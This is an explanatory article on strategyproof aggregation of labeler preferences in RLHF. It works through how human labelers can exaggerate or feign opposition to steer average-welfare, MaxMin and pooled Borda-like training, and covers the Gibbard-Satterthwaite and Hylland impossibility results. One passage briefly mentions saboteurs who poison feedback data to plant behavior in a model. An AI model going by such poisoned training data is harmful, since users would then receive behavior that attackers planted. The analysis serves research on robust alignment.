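# Strategyproof aggregation of human preferences for AI alignment: honest feedback versus a policy that reflects the population

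## What does it mean for honest feedback to be a person's best strategy?

A rule for combining people's preferences is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misstating their own. The concept belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Voting theorists proved the central results in the 1970s. The topic now matters for AI because developers train language models on the judgments of many people who disagree, and must combine those judgments into a single model. A person who understands how the developer combines them may therefore do better by answering tactically than honestly.

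A developer would like a combining rule under which no one can gain by answering tactically instead of honestly, and which produces a model that serves the population well. Whether one rule can do both depends a good deal on what "honest", "gain" and "well" mean.

### From comparisons to a policy

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that RLHF is appealing because people recognize good behavior far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. So developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores every output, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

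In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this procedure with k labelers, the people giving feedback, who have a stake in the result. Each labeler receives n pairs of outputs and can't choose which pairs. Every pair comes with a situation s, such as a user's question, and the labeler marks the output they prefer. The training algorithm keeps track of who gave which answer and produces a policy π, a rule that picks an output a in every situation s.

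Each labeler i judges outputs by a reward function of the form

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a).

φ(s,a) is a list of numbers describing the features of output a in situation s, and θ, the labeler's reward parameter, is a list of weights for how much the labeler likes or dislikes each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Everyone, including the developer, knows φ, but only the labeler knows θ.

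The linear form is less restrictive than it looks. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that reward has to be linear only in the chosen features, so a modeler can capture more complicated tastes by adding features. Some real reward models are also linear in this way. Developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use what remains to compute φ, and fit a layer of weights on top. But they often train φ along with the weights, in which case the linear model is a simplification.

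A small example from a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question in two ways, and each answer has two features, which we label directness and caution only for illustration. Output a has features (½, ½), so it is somewhat direct and somewhat cautious. Output b has features (¾, 0), so it is very direct but gives no warnings. Ann cares only about directness, so her θ is (1, 0), and she gets a reward of ½ from a and ¾ from b. Ben cares only about caution, so his θ is (0, 1), and he gets ½ from a and 0 from b.

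### How strength of preference shows up in the answers

People do not answer such questions like machines. Asked twice, Ann might choose differently. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley-Terry model, which economists know as a logit model. It gives the probability that a labeler picks b over a as

P(b over a) = exp(r(s,b)) / (exp(r(s,a)) + exp(r(s,b))).

The chance that a labeler picks b depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Ann's gap is ¼, so the formula gives a 56% chance that she picks b. A labeler with θ = (4, 0) ranks the two outputs as Ann does, but has a gap of 1 and a 73% chance of picking b. With θ = (10, 0), the chance is 92%. The stronger a labeler's preference (its intensity), the more consistently they pick the output they prefer.

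The algorithm works backward from a labeler's choices to estimate θ. If Ann judges the pair 100 times and picks b 56 times, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 56/44, about 0.24, close to the true ¼. One pair is not enough to recover θ, because a labeler with θ = (3, 1) also has a gap of ¼ between these outputs. The developer therefore also needs comparisons in which directness and caution vary in other proportions. Coverage describes how well the comparisons a labeler saw determine the value of the policies that matter.

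All this depends on having repeated answers from the same person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that repetition reveals an individual's choice probabilities, and through them the underlying differences in reward. Developers ordinarily lose this information because in pooled RLHF they fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a reward function for a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain all the answers together.

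Halpern and colleagues explain why that user can mislead, as a simple example shows. In one population, a quarter of the people prefer output x to output y by a gap of 5, and the rest prefer y by a gap of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, x wins 99% of comparisons in the first group and 27% in the second, or 45% overall. In another population, everyone prefers y by a gap of 0.2, and x again wins 45%. Yet on average, people in the first population are better off with x, by 0.5, and people in the second are better off with y. If each person answers only once, no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two populations.

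This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues keep each labeler's answers apart and estimate k separate reward parameters, one per labeler. Doing so requires a strong assumption about how the data is collected. It also gives labelers a way to misreport. If consistent answers are taken as a sign of strong preferences, a labeler can exaggerate the strength of their preferences by answering more consistently than they honestly would.

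### What counts as serving the population

Labeler i's utility from a policy, written J_i(π), is the average reward that labeler i truly gets from it across the situations the system will meet. Social welfare is the average of these utilities over the labelers:

W(π) = (J_1(π) + … + J_k(π)) / k.

For Ann and Ben, always giving output a yields welfare ½, since each of them gets ½. Always giving b yields (¾ + 0)/2 = ⅜. The best policy, π*, is therefore to give a. Two measures then express how far another policy falls short:

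- The suboptimality of π is the difference W(π*) − W(π). For b it is ½ − ⅜ = ⅛.
- The approximation ratio of π is the quotient W(π)/W(π*). For b it is ⅜ divided by ½, or ¾: the policy achieves three quarters of the possible welfare.

Gölz and colleagues use the same quotient upside down, best over achieved, and call its worst case the distortion of a method.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, a limit that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains for RLHF. Adding one point to every reward in the example changes neither the labelers' behavior nor the suboptimality of b, but it raises b's approximation ratio from ¾ to 11/12. The ratio is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point. In the linear model, the choice of features fixes that point, so the ratio is well defined there.

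Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the labelers represent the population the system is for. If they don't, a policy can maximize social welfare in this technical sense and still suit the actual users badly.

Averaging is only one way to define "what the population wants", and the earlier example of a split population is enough to distinguish it from the main alternatives. A quarter of that population prefer x by 5 and three quarters prefer y by 1, so the average favors x.

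- The majority winner (in social choice theory, the Condorcet winner) is the output that most people prefer to each alternative in a head-to-head vote, and here that is y.
- A rule for the worst-off person, the idea behind a method called MaxMin-RLHF, picks whatever leaves the least satisfied person best off; if y is worth zero to everyone, x would leave most people at −1, so this rule also picks y.
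- Proportional representation would give x a quarter of the time and y the rest.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a near tie to motivate the proportional view. When just over half the population prefers one output and just under half prefers the other, standard RLHF without its drift penalty always produces the output the majority prefers.

There are still arguments for using average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if society's preferences over risky prospects obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so weighting everyone equally is a further choice. Gölz and colleagues defend average utility more modestly, as a minimum standard that any method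 should meet.

A harder problem is that averaging compares one person's points with another's, and Bradley-Terry sets the scale of each person's points by how consistently they choose. If Ann and her sister have identical tastes but her sister chooses more consistently, her sister's θ comes out larger and carries more weight. It is not obvious that more consistent people should have more influence. The theoretical results on strategic feedback mostly take the scale as given.

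### Strategyproof and nearly strategyproof

Ann gets ½ from the policy that is best for the group but would get ¾ from b, so she has a motive to misreport. Whether she can gain by misreporting depends on the training method.

Write θ*_i for labeler i's true reward parameter, D*_i for the answers labeler i gives when honest, and D_−i for the answers of everybody else. If the labeler instead answers as though their parameter were some false θ̃_i, call the resulting answers D̃_i. The training method turns all the answers into a policy π(D). Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method strategyproof if, for every labeler i, every possible D_−i and every false θ̃_i,

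E[J_i(π(D*_i, D_−i))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D_−i))].

Honesty is labeler i's best strategy if, whatever the other labelers do, no lie leads to a policy that is better for labeler i on average over the randomness in the answers. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant.

Both sides of the inequality use J_i with the labeler's true parameter, because a labeler who lies still has to live with the policy and judges it by their real tastes. The labeler cares about the policy itself, so a lie that distorts the fitted reward model without changing any output gains nothing. The demanding requirement is that honesty must be best whatever the other labelers do, even if they lie, which means the labeler doesn't need to guess their behavior. The inequality is weak, so a lie may do equally well. The definition also considers only one person at a time, so two labelers who coordinate their lies could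 both gain under a method that satisfies it.

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. A developer who ignores all the labels and always ships output b has a strategyproof method, but it leaves Ben worse off. Combining strategyproofness with high welfare is harder. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

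That result is a reason to relax the requirement. A method is ε-strategyproof if the same inequality holds after subtracting a small amount ε from the right-hand side:

E[J_i(π(D*_i, D_−i))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D_−i))] − ε.

A labeler can then gain at most ε by lying. Since ε is measured in reward, whether it is small depends on how much reward is at stake. If a and b are the only possible outputs, every method is ¼-strategyproof for Ann, because her rewards for the two differ by only ¼. When ε is small compared with the gap between a labeler's best and worst outputs, the hope is that the labeler will not bother to lie, because finding a profitable lie takes some knowledge of the method and of the other labelers' answers. This is a guess about human behavior and does not follow from the definition.

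### Why a lie is a false θ

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a labeler picks a parameter, either their true one or a false one, and the Bradley-Terry formula for that parameter then generates the labels at random. The definition deliberately doesn't let a labeler change individual labels.

If the definition were based on single labels, hardly any method that responds to the labels could pass, because even honest labels are noisy. Suppose Ann honestly judges a against b 100 times. On average she picks b 56 times, but in about one run in eleven she will by chance pick it fewer than 50 times, and the fitted model will then wrongly show that she prefers a. If she could flip labels until b had 56 wins, she would be better off, and the developer would have a more accurate picture of her preferences. Under a definition based on single labels, this correction would count as a profitable manipulation,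 so methods would fail for reasons that have little to do with lying.

Treating a lie as a false reward parameter θ covers only the lies that some linear reward function could have produced. A real labeler could answer political questions according to one false θ and medical questions according to another, or could plan every answer in advance, with no randomness. A guarantee against false parameters does not automatically extend to these strategies.

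Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving out noise. In their version, people report θ directly, and a mechanism is strategyproof if no one can improve their own expected outcome by reporting a false θ. The obvious lie is then to exaggerate, as when Ann reports (10, 0) instead of (1, 0). In the comparison setting, she tells the same lie by picking b 92% of the time when her true rate is 56%.

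### Strategic, careless and malicious labelers

Strategyproofness addresses one of several causes of bad feedback, strategic misreporting. A strategic labeler has real preferences about the policy and misreports only when doing so leads to a policy they like better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes the view that labelers become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeler skews their answers so that a language model repeats narratives they favor. This labeler is a legitimate member of the population, and their true preferences count toward social welfare like anyone else's. The remedy is to change the rule so that misreporting no longer gets them a better result. But *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists payment beside influence as a motive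 for misreporting, and someone who answers for the money may not care about the policy at all, in which case the definition above does not cover them.

A careless labeler has nothing to gain by misreporting and may have no opinion to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave what amounted to random replies. In the Bradley-Terry model, coin-flipping and sincere indifference both give a fitted θ close to zero, so they can't be told apart. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions. This is worse than pure coin-flipping, which would mostly dilute the average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent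 labelers reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. These labelers can therefore change the results substantially, but they were not necessarily all careless, since a person with a weak or conflicted view also answers inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one option 75% of the time can express a real but weak preference.

A combining rule with better incentives does little to reduce careless feedback. For that, developers rely on repeated questions, test items with known answers, and contracts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that these tools are unavailable when the feedback comes from ordinary anonymous users.

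A saboteur wants to damage the system or plant some behavior in it. Researchers who study this threat usually assume that an attacker can alter a limited fraction of the data at will, and they look for training methods that limit the harm. In the strategic model, by contrast, all k labelers may lie, but each lies only for a gain that the developer can describe and try to remove. Social welfare normally doesn't count a saboteur's wishes, and no rule that serves the population well will make honesty attractive to someone who wants the opposite.

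A developer often cannot tell from the labels alone which kind of person produced them. Someone who picks the answer without warnings 92% of the time may sincerely hold θ = (10, 0), may be Ann exaggerating, or may be trying to make the chatbot dangerous. A strategyproof method removes Ann's reason to exaggerate without requiring the developer to find out which of the three produced the labels.

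## How can a labeler gain by misreporting to existing training methods?

Some recent methods estimate a reward parameter for each labeler or group, then maximize either the average reward or the reward of whoever is worst off. Ordinary RLHF pools the feedback without separating the labelers. Ann, who cares only about directness and prefers output b to a, can manipulate all of these methods, though the lies that help her differ between methods.

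### Maximizing average reward

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a method that learns a separate reward function for each party and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then picks the policy that does best when every estimate takes its least favorable value within that margin. The method mainly uses Nash welfare, which multiplies the parties' utilities together, but a developer can use the average instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine the version with the average and assume enough data to make the estimates exact. The method then amounts to adding up the reported parameters and choosing the output that scores best on the sum.

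If Ann truthfully reports (1, 0) and Ben truthfully reports (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1). Output a has features (½, ½) and scores 1, while output b has features (¾, 0) and scores ¾, so the method chooses a. Now suppose Ann reports (1, −1), as if she disliked caution as much as she likes directness. The sum becomes (1, 0), so a scores ½, b still scores ¾, and the method chooses b. Ann's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, Ben's falls from ½ to 0, and social welfare falls from ½ to ⅜.

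This lie changes her answers only modestly. The false parameter implies a gap of ¾, so she picks b 68% of the time instead of 56%. The developer doesn't know her true rate, and 68 picks out of 100 look like those of an ordinary labeler with a somewhat stronger preference.

With only two outputs, Ann just needs to claim a bigger gap than Ben's, which is ½ in favor of a. Plain exaggeration would work just as well, since (3, 0) also implies a gap of ¾. Rescaling every parameter to length 1, so that nobody can claim more total strength than anyone else, would not stop her. She can report (0.45, −0.89), which has length 1 but puts most of her weight on the feature that counts against a, and b then beats a by 0.34 to 0.28.

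These sums leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Adding it makes lying easier. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives the standard formula, in which the trained model's probability for an output is proportional to the original model's probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Say the original model produces a and b equally often and β is ⅛. If both labelers are honest, the trained model produces b 27% of the time. If Ann claims a gap of ½, the figure is 50%, and if she claims ¾, it is 73%. With the penalty, every bit of exaggeration helps Ann a little, whatever Ben says, whereas without it a lie helps only if it is large enough to change the winner, so she has to know roughly what Ben will say.

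Ben has the same motive. If both of them exaggerate as far as the developer allows, their claims cancel and the method produces a tie. With many labelers and two outputs, if everyone exaggerates this much, the method only counts how many labelers prefer each output. The developer then loses the information on how strongly labelers prefer one output to the other, which separate estimates were supposed to supply.

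### Protecting the worst-off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem with pooled training. In its simulations, when one group of labelers outnumbered another ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices correctly 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%. The method sorts labelers into a fixed number of groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their answers, refitting the models, and repeating until the groups stop changing. During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group worst off under the current policy and adjusts the policy in that group's favor.

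To gain under this method, Ann has to appear badly off, so exaggerating her enthusiasm doesn't help. If she reports (10, 0), she appears to get 5 from a and 7.5 from b. She looks well off either way, so the algorithm's choice depends on somebody else's report.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' example pairs Ann with a labeler, here called Carla, who cares equally about both features and has θ = (½, ½). Carla gets ½ from a, as Ann does, and ⅜ from b. If both report honestly, the lowest reward is ½ under a and ⅜ under b, so the method chooses a. If Ann instead reports (1, −1), her reported reward is 0 from a and ¾ from b. The lowest reported reward is then 0 under a and ⅜ under b, so the method switches to b, and Ann's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

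This calculation assumes the policy always produces the same output. If the policy can randomize, it does better on Ann's report by producing b with probability 4/7. Both labelers then appear to get 3/7, and Ann's true reward is 9/14, or about 0.64. But she can still get the full ¾ by falsely reporting (½, −1), which understates how much she likes directness. She then appears to get −¼ from a and ⅜ from b, so she looks worse off than Carla under every mixture, and the method always produces b.

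Social welfare rises in this example, from ½ to 9/16, because Ann gains more than Carla loses. But the outcome is worse by the method's own goal, since the worst-off person now gets ⅜ instead of ½. So proving that a method is not strategyproof doesn't by itself show that lying hurts the population on average.

The example also treats each labeler as a separate group. Chakraborty and colleagues used two groups for 60 simulated labelers in their larger experiment, and with so few groups, a single liar would have little effect among the honest labelers in the same group. A few labelers who coordinated their answers might do more harm. If the algorithm put them in a group of their own, the method would protect that group as much as one containing everyone else, because it ignores group size.

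### How much damage can one liar do?

Under the welfare-maximizing method, Ann's lie eliminated a quarter of the achievable welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove by construction that a single liar can eliminate nearly all of it.

Suppose there are eleven labelers, and the developer assumes that no labeler's reward parameter θ is longer than 10. Each output has three features, with a = (0.99, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0.1, 0.995). Ten labelers have θ = (1, 0, 0), so each gets 0.99 from a and nothing from b. The eleventh, Dan, has θ = (0, 1, 0), so he gets nothing from a and 0.1 from b. No labeler values the third feature. If everyone reports honestly, a wins with a total reward of 9.9, compared with 0.1 for b.

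Dan reports (0, 0, 10), claiming to care strongly about the feature that nobody cares about. The total for b is now 9.95, above the 9.9 for a, so the method chooses b. Dan gains 0.1 and the other ten lose 0.99 each. The approximation ratio is about 1%, and shrinking b's second feature brings the ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

The idle feature is useful because it lets Dan report a strong preference for b. If he had only exaggerated his real preference, as (0, 10, 0), he would have added 1 point to b and lost. He could also win without the idle feature by pretending to hate the feature everyone else likes. If he reported (−9.94, 1, 0), b would win by a similarly small margin.

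According to the abstract of the published version, one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment". How far this holds depends on how strong the honest labelers' preferences are. In the general construction, each honest labeler has a preference of strength B/(k−1), where B is the maximum parameter length and k is the number of labelers, while the liar can report a preference of strength B. The honest labelers together therefore carry almost exactly the weight of one liar, and each one's preference gets weaker as their number grows.

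If the strength of each opposing labeler stays fixed as their number grows, the liar soon can't outweigh them. Dan's most effective lie combines false enthusiasm for b with false dislike of a, for a claimed gap of about 14. That is enough to outweigh fourteen labelers of strength 1, two of strength 5, or one of strength 10, but it would achieve nothing against a hundred labelers of strength 1.

The proposition gives the welfare loss as nearly BL (about 10 in the example), where L is the greatest length of an output's feature list. But the proof adds up the labelers' utilities, whereas social welfare is defined as their average. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.009, a loss of roughly BL/k. The method prefers b to a only if Dan's claimed gap is at least as large as everyone else's combined loss, and no claimed gap can exceed 2BL, so one liar who gains from the lie can lower average welfare by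 at most 2BL/k. Doubling the number of labelers halves that limit. It does not similarly limit the approximation ratio, because the best achievable welfare in the construction is itself small.

The danger depends on how far the cap lies above ordinary strengths of preference. If a labeler always picks the same output, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best-fitting gap, so the cap alone determines how much that labeler counts. A developer can lower the cap, but this also understates the sincere preferences of people who feel strongly. The risk is greatest on questions where most people have mild views and one person is willing to feign a strong one.

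### Pooled RLHF as a Borda count

Pooled RLHF limits this kind of exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, because each answer counts as one vote however strongly the labeler feels. Suppose Ann and Ben judge a against b equally often. If Ann honestly picks b 56% of the time and Ben 38%, b wins 47% of the pooled comparisons and a gets the higher score. If Ann raises her rate to 68%, b wins 53% and gets the higher score instead. But no labeler can pick b more than 100% of the time, and that limit stops Dan. If he always picks b while his ten honest colleagues pick a 73% of the time, b still wins only 34% of the comparisons. He would succeed if their gaps were 0.1 instead of 0.99, because they would then be choosing almost at random.

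With three or more outputs, labelers can also manipulate the result without exaggerating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled RLHF ranks outputs as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

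Fitting the reward model adjusts the scores until, for every output, the number of wins predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula matches the number in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the output with the most actual wins gets the highest score. An output's total number of wins across all pairs is its Borda score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any output. Halpern and colleagues point out that real training meets none of these conditions exactly, because developers see a sparse sample of comparisons and fit a model that has to generalize across prompts. Real reward models therefore only approximate a Borda count. The issue remains without a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language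 model directly on the comparisons, also follows the Borda order, in that the output with the highest Borda count gets the largest increase in probability relative to the original model.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority likes blue best.

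Blue's supporters already pick blue over red whenever they see that pair, so they can't help blue any further there. But they can help it by picking green over red, which amounts to ranking red last.

| Blue supporters who rank red last | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 5 | 6 | 4 |

If one supporter lies, the result is a tie, which already benefits that person if the developer breaks ties at random. A second supporter can then decide the result alone by lying, which is enough to violate strategyproofness. If all five people answer consistently and honestly, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. After two people lie, the rewards are 0.54 for blue, 0.27 for red and 0 for green, so a system trained to maximize reward produces blue.

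In this example the liars belong to a majority that arguably should have won anyway, but Borda counting also lets small groups gain by lying. Kim and colleagues prove that under this rule a group's size does not limit how much it can gain by misreporting. Suppose the example is extended to 100 possible outputs. Of the population, 98% rank y first and x second, and 2% rank x first and y second. Honest rankings give y an average of 98.98 points and x 98.02. If the 2% move y to the bottom of their ranking, y drops to 97.02 and x wins. Everyone prefers x and y to the other 98 outputs, but ranking those outputs above y lets each minority labeler take 98 points from it.

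This is a worst case, since it needs the whole majority to agree on its second choice, but it shows that the developer's choice of comparisons affects how much a labeler can gain by lying. If labelers in the five-person example compared only red and blue, blue would win by three to two and nobody could gain by lying about green. Shirali and colleagues found that the choice of comparisons can matter a great deal even when everyone is honest. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

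Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from known results in voting theory about Borda counts, and they did not test it on labelers. The incentive also depends on the trained system always producing the top-scoring output. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when people choose without noise and the system instead samples its outputs according to its learned probabilities.

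### Exaggeration and false opposition

In each of these cases, honest answers lead to a compromise, but the liar prefers another option. The lie widens the reported gap between that favorite and the compromise, either by overstating how good the favorite is or by pretending that the compromise is bad. Labelers can do both when training maximizes average reward. Under MaxMin-RLHF, only claiming that the compromise is bad works, because labelers who seem content don't affect the result. Under pooled RLHF, a labeler whose answers are perfectly consistent can't exaggerate further, but can still rank the compromise below options that nobody wants. Discarding all information about intensity therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate, but labelers can still gain by pretending to dislike the compromise.

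## Why can no fully strategyproof rule serve the population well?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule is open to manipulation, and that the exceptions are unattractive. Changing how the answers are counted therefore doesn't solve the problem of misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive their 1/k limit on strategyproof training methods from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem.

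### Three outputs are enough to create a dictator

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that collect a ranking from each voter and pick one output without using chance. If three or more outputs can win under such a rule, it is either open to manipulation or dictatorial, meaning that the same voter always gets their favorite of the outputs that can win. With only two outputs, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the output you like less can only help that output.

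A proof for two voters shows why the third output matters. Suppose Ann and Ben can each hold any ranking of x, y and z, and that the rule never picks an output if both of them prefer another one. (A strategyproof rule that can pick all three outputs always has this property.)

1. Ann ranks x, y, z and Ben ranks y, x, z. Both prefer x to z, so the rule picks x or y. Say it picks x; if it picks y, the rest of the proof runs with the two names exchanged.
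2. Ben now reports y, z, x instead. Both still prefer y to z, so the rule again picks x or y. If it picked y, Ben would have gained by misreporting in step 1. So it picks x, which Ben now ranks last.
3. If Ben truly ranks x last, any other report that changed the result would pay. So as long as Ann reports x, y, z, the rule picks x whatever Ben says. It must also do so if she reports x, z, y, since otherwise she would switch to x, y, z. Ann can therefore force x by ranking it first.
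4. The same steps for y and z show that either Ann can force y or Ben can force z. Ben can't have that power, because Ann might rank x first while he ranks z first, and the rule can't pick both. So Ann can force y, and by the same reasoning z. She is a dictator.

In step 2 Ben uses the lie that defeated red in the Borda example, ranking the compromise below an output that nobody wants. To make that lie useless, the rule has to ignore Ben's ranking. With only two outputs, x and y, Ben has no third output to rank above x, and a rule such as "x unless both prefer y" is strategyproof without a dictator.

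### Adding chance

A trained model can randomize among outputs, so a result that covers only deterministic rules isn't enough. Noise in the labels also makes the policy vary, even if the training algorithm is deterministic.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the theorem to rules that use rankings without ties to set the probability of choosing each output. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it picks at random, with odds fixed in advance, among simpler rules that are each unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule uses only one person's ballot. A duple rule always chooses from the same two outputs. Two examples of such mixtures are choosing the top output on a randomly drawn ballot and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn outputs. Gibbard called these examples unattractive.

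In the proof, a voter swaps two neighboring outputs in their ranking. Under a strategyproof rule, the swap can move probability only between those two outputs, and never away from the one that moves up. Otherwise, a voter with suitable utilities could gain by misreporting their ranking. The Borda count breaks this condition because when one of blue's supporters moves green above red, the probability of blue rises from zero to a half.

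The effect of one voter's swap of x and y therefore can't depend on where other voters put any third output. Gibbard shows that this effect is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the voter's own ranking and one that depends only on how everybody orders x and y. Added up over all possible swaps, the first terms make up the unilateral rules and the second terms make up the two-output votes.

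If the rule must also never pick an output that everyone ranks below another, and there are at least three outputs, only random dictatorships remain. These still miss good compromises. Suppose Ann values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, while Ben values z at 1, y at 0.9 and x at 0. Choosing Ann's or Ben's favorite with equal probability gives each an expected reward of 0.5, but y would give both 0.9 for certain.

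### From a vote to a training problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof RLHF method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k−1)/k, however much data it receives (Theorem 3.5), and an approximation ratio of at most 1/k (Corollary 3.6). They prove the theorem by turning an election into a training problem, so that a strategyproof training method would yield a strategyproof voting rule.

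The training problem has a single situation and one output for each alternative in the election. Each output has its own feature, so the first has feature vector (1, 0, 0, …), the second has (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. A labeler's θ is then a list of rewards, one per output, and any list is possible. The proof converts a voter's ranking into rewards by assigning 1 to the first choice and 1 − δ to the second, for a very small δ. Every other output gets δ times the number of outputs ranked below it. With four outputs and δ = 0.01, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

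The voting rule feeds these rewards into the training method and returns the method's output. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the matching labeler could gain by reporting a false θ. So if the training method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too, and it must either have a dictator or choose from at most two outputs.

Suppose there are ten labelers and four outputs. The first labeler is the dictator and ranks the outputs a, b, c, d, while the other nine rank them b, c, d, a. The rule picks a, which is worth 1 to the dictator and 0 to everyone else, so the average reward is 0.1. Output b would have been worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to each of the others, for an average of 0.999. As δ, the gap between the dictator's rewards for a and b, shrinks toward 0, the approximation ratio approaches 1/10 and the suboptimality approaches 9/10.

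A rule limited to two outputs can do even worse. If it can pick only c or d, and all ten labelers rank the outputs in the order a, b, c, d, each labeler gets at most 0.01 instead of 1. The ratio is 1% and falls toward zero as δ shrinks.

The dictator example doesn't depend on the second choice being worth nearly 1. If b were worth nothing to the dictator, the ratio would be 1/9 instead of 1/10. For rules that use chance, though, the proof requires a widely shared second choice.

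### Does the ceiling hold for lotteries?

For lotteries, Kleine Buening and colleagues consider labelers who each have a different favorite but share a second choice. With ten labelers, each favorite has a total reward of about 1, and the shared second choice has nearly 10. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favorite, so it achieves about a tenth of the best possible welfare. Two-output votes don't help much, because the proof includes many outputs that could be the shared second choice. If there are 1,000 of them, the two-output votes must give at least one a chance of no more than 2 in 1,000, and the proof makes that one the shared second choice.

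This argument treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship, which Gibbard did not prove. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that a coin flip between one voter's top two outputs is also strategyproof. In the example with ten labelers, the coin flip picks the shared second choice half the time and achieves about 55% of the best welfare, compared with 10% under a dictatorship.

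A construction from Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's proof fixes this. Each labeler now has 99 private favorites, all worth nearly 1, with the shared output just below them in hundredth place. One can assume the rule treats all outputs alike, since shuffling their names at random never lowers its worst-case ratio. A unilateral rule then can't give the shared output more than a 1 in 100 chance. If it did, some higher-ranked output would have a smaller chance, and the labeler would gain by swapping the two on the ballot. The ratio is now at most about 11%, and adding more private favorites brings it closer to 10%.

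A more serious gap is that Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof establishes a weaker form of honesty than Gibbard's theorem requires. A ranking alone doesn't determine how a voter compares lotteries, so Gibbard requires honesty to be best for every utility function that fits the ranking. The voting rule in the proof is guaranteed to make honesty best only for the one list of rewards assigned to each ranking. Lederer, in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies this weaker requirement, under which honesty has to be best only for a chosen set of utility functions. Gibbard's theorem doesn't describe the rules that meet only the weaker requirement.

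The training method itself must be strategyproof for every θ, so the proof needs a theorem about numerical reports. Aanund Hylland proved one in 1980. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) summarizes his result. Up to the treatment of ties, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that are certain to pick an option when it is everyone's favorite. Any random dictatorship achieves only about 1/k in the example with a shared second choice, so Hylland's theorem completes the proof for methods that meet this condition.

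With finitely many noisy labels, however, no method that responds to the labels can meet the condition, because ten labelers who agree will occasionally, by chance, give the same answers as ten who disagree. Without the condition, nobody has an explicit description of all strategyproof rules. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen called this an open problem in 2013, and Wojtowicz and colleagues still described it as one in 2026.

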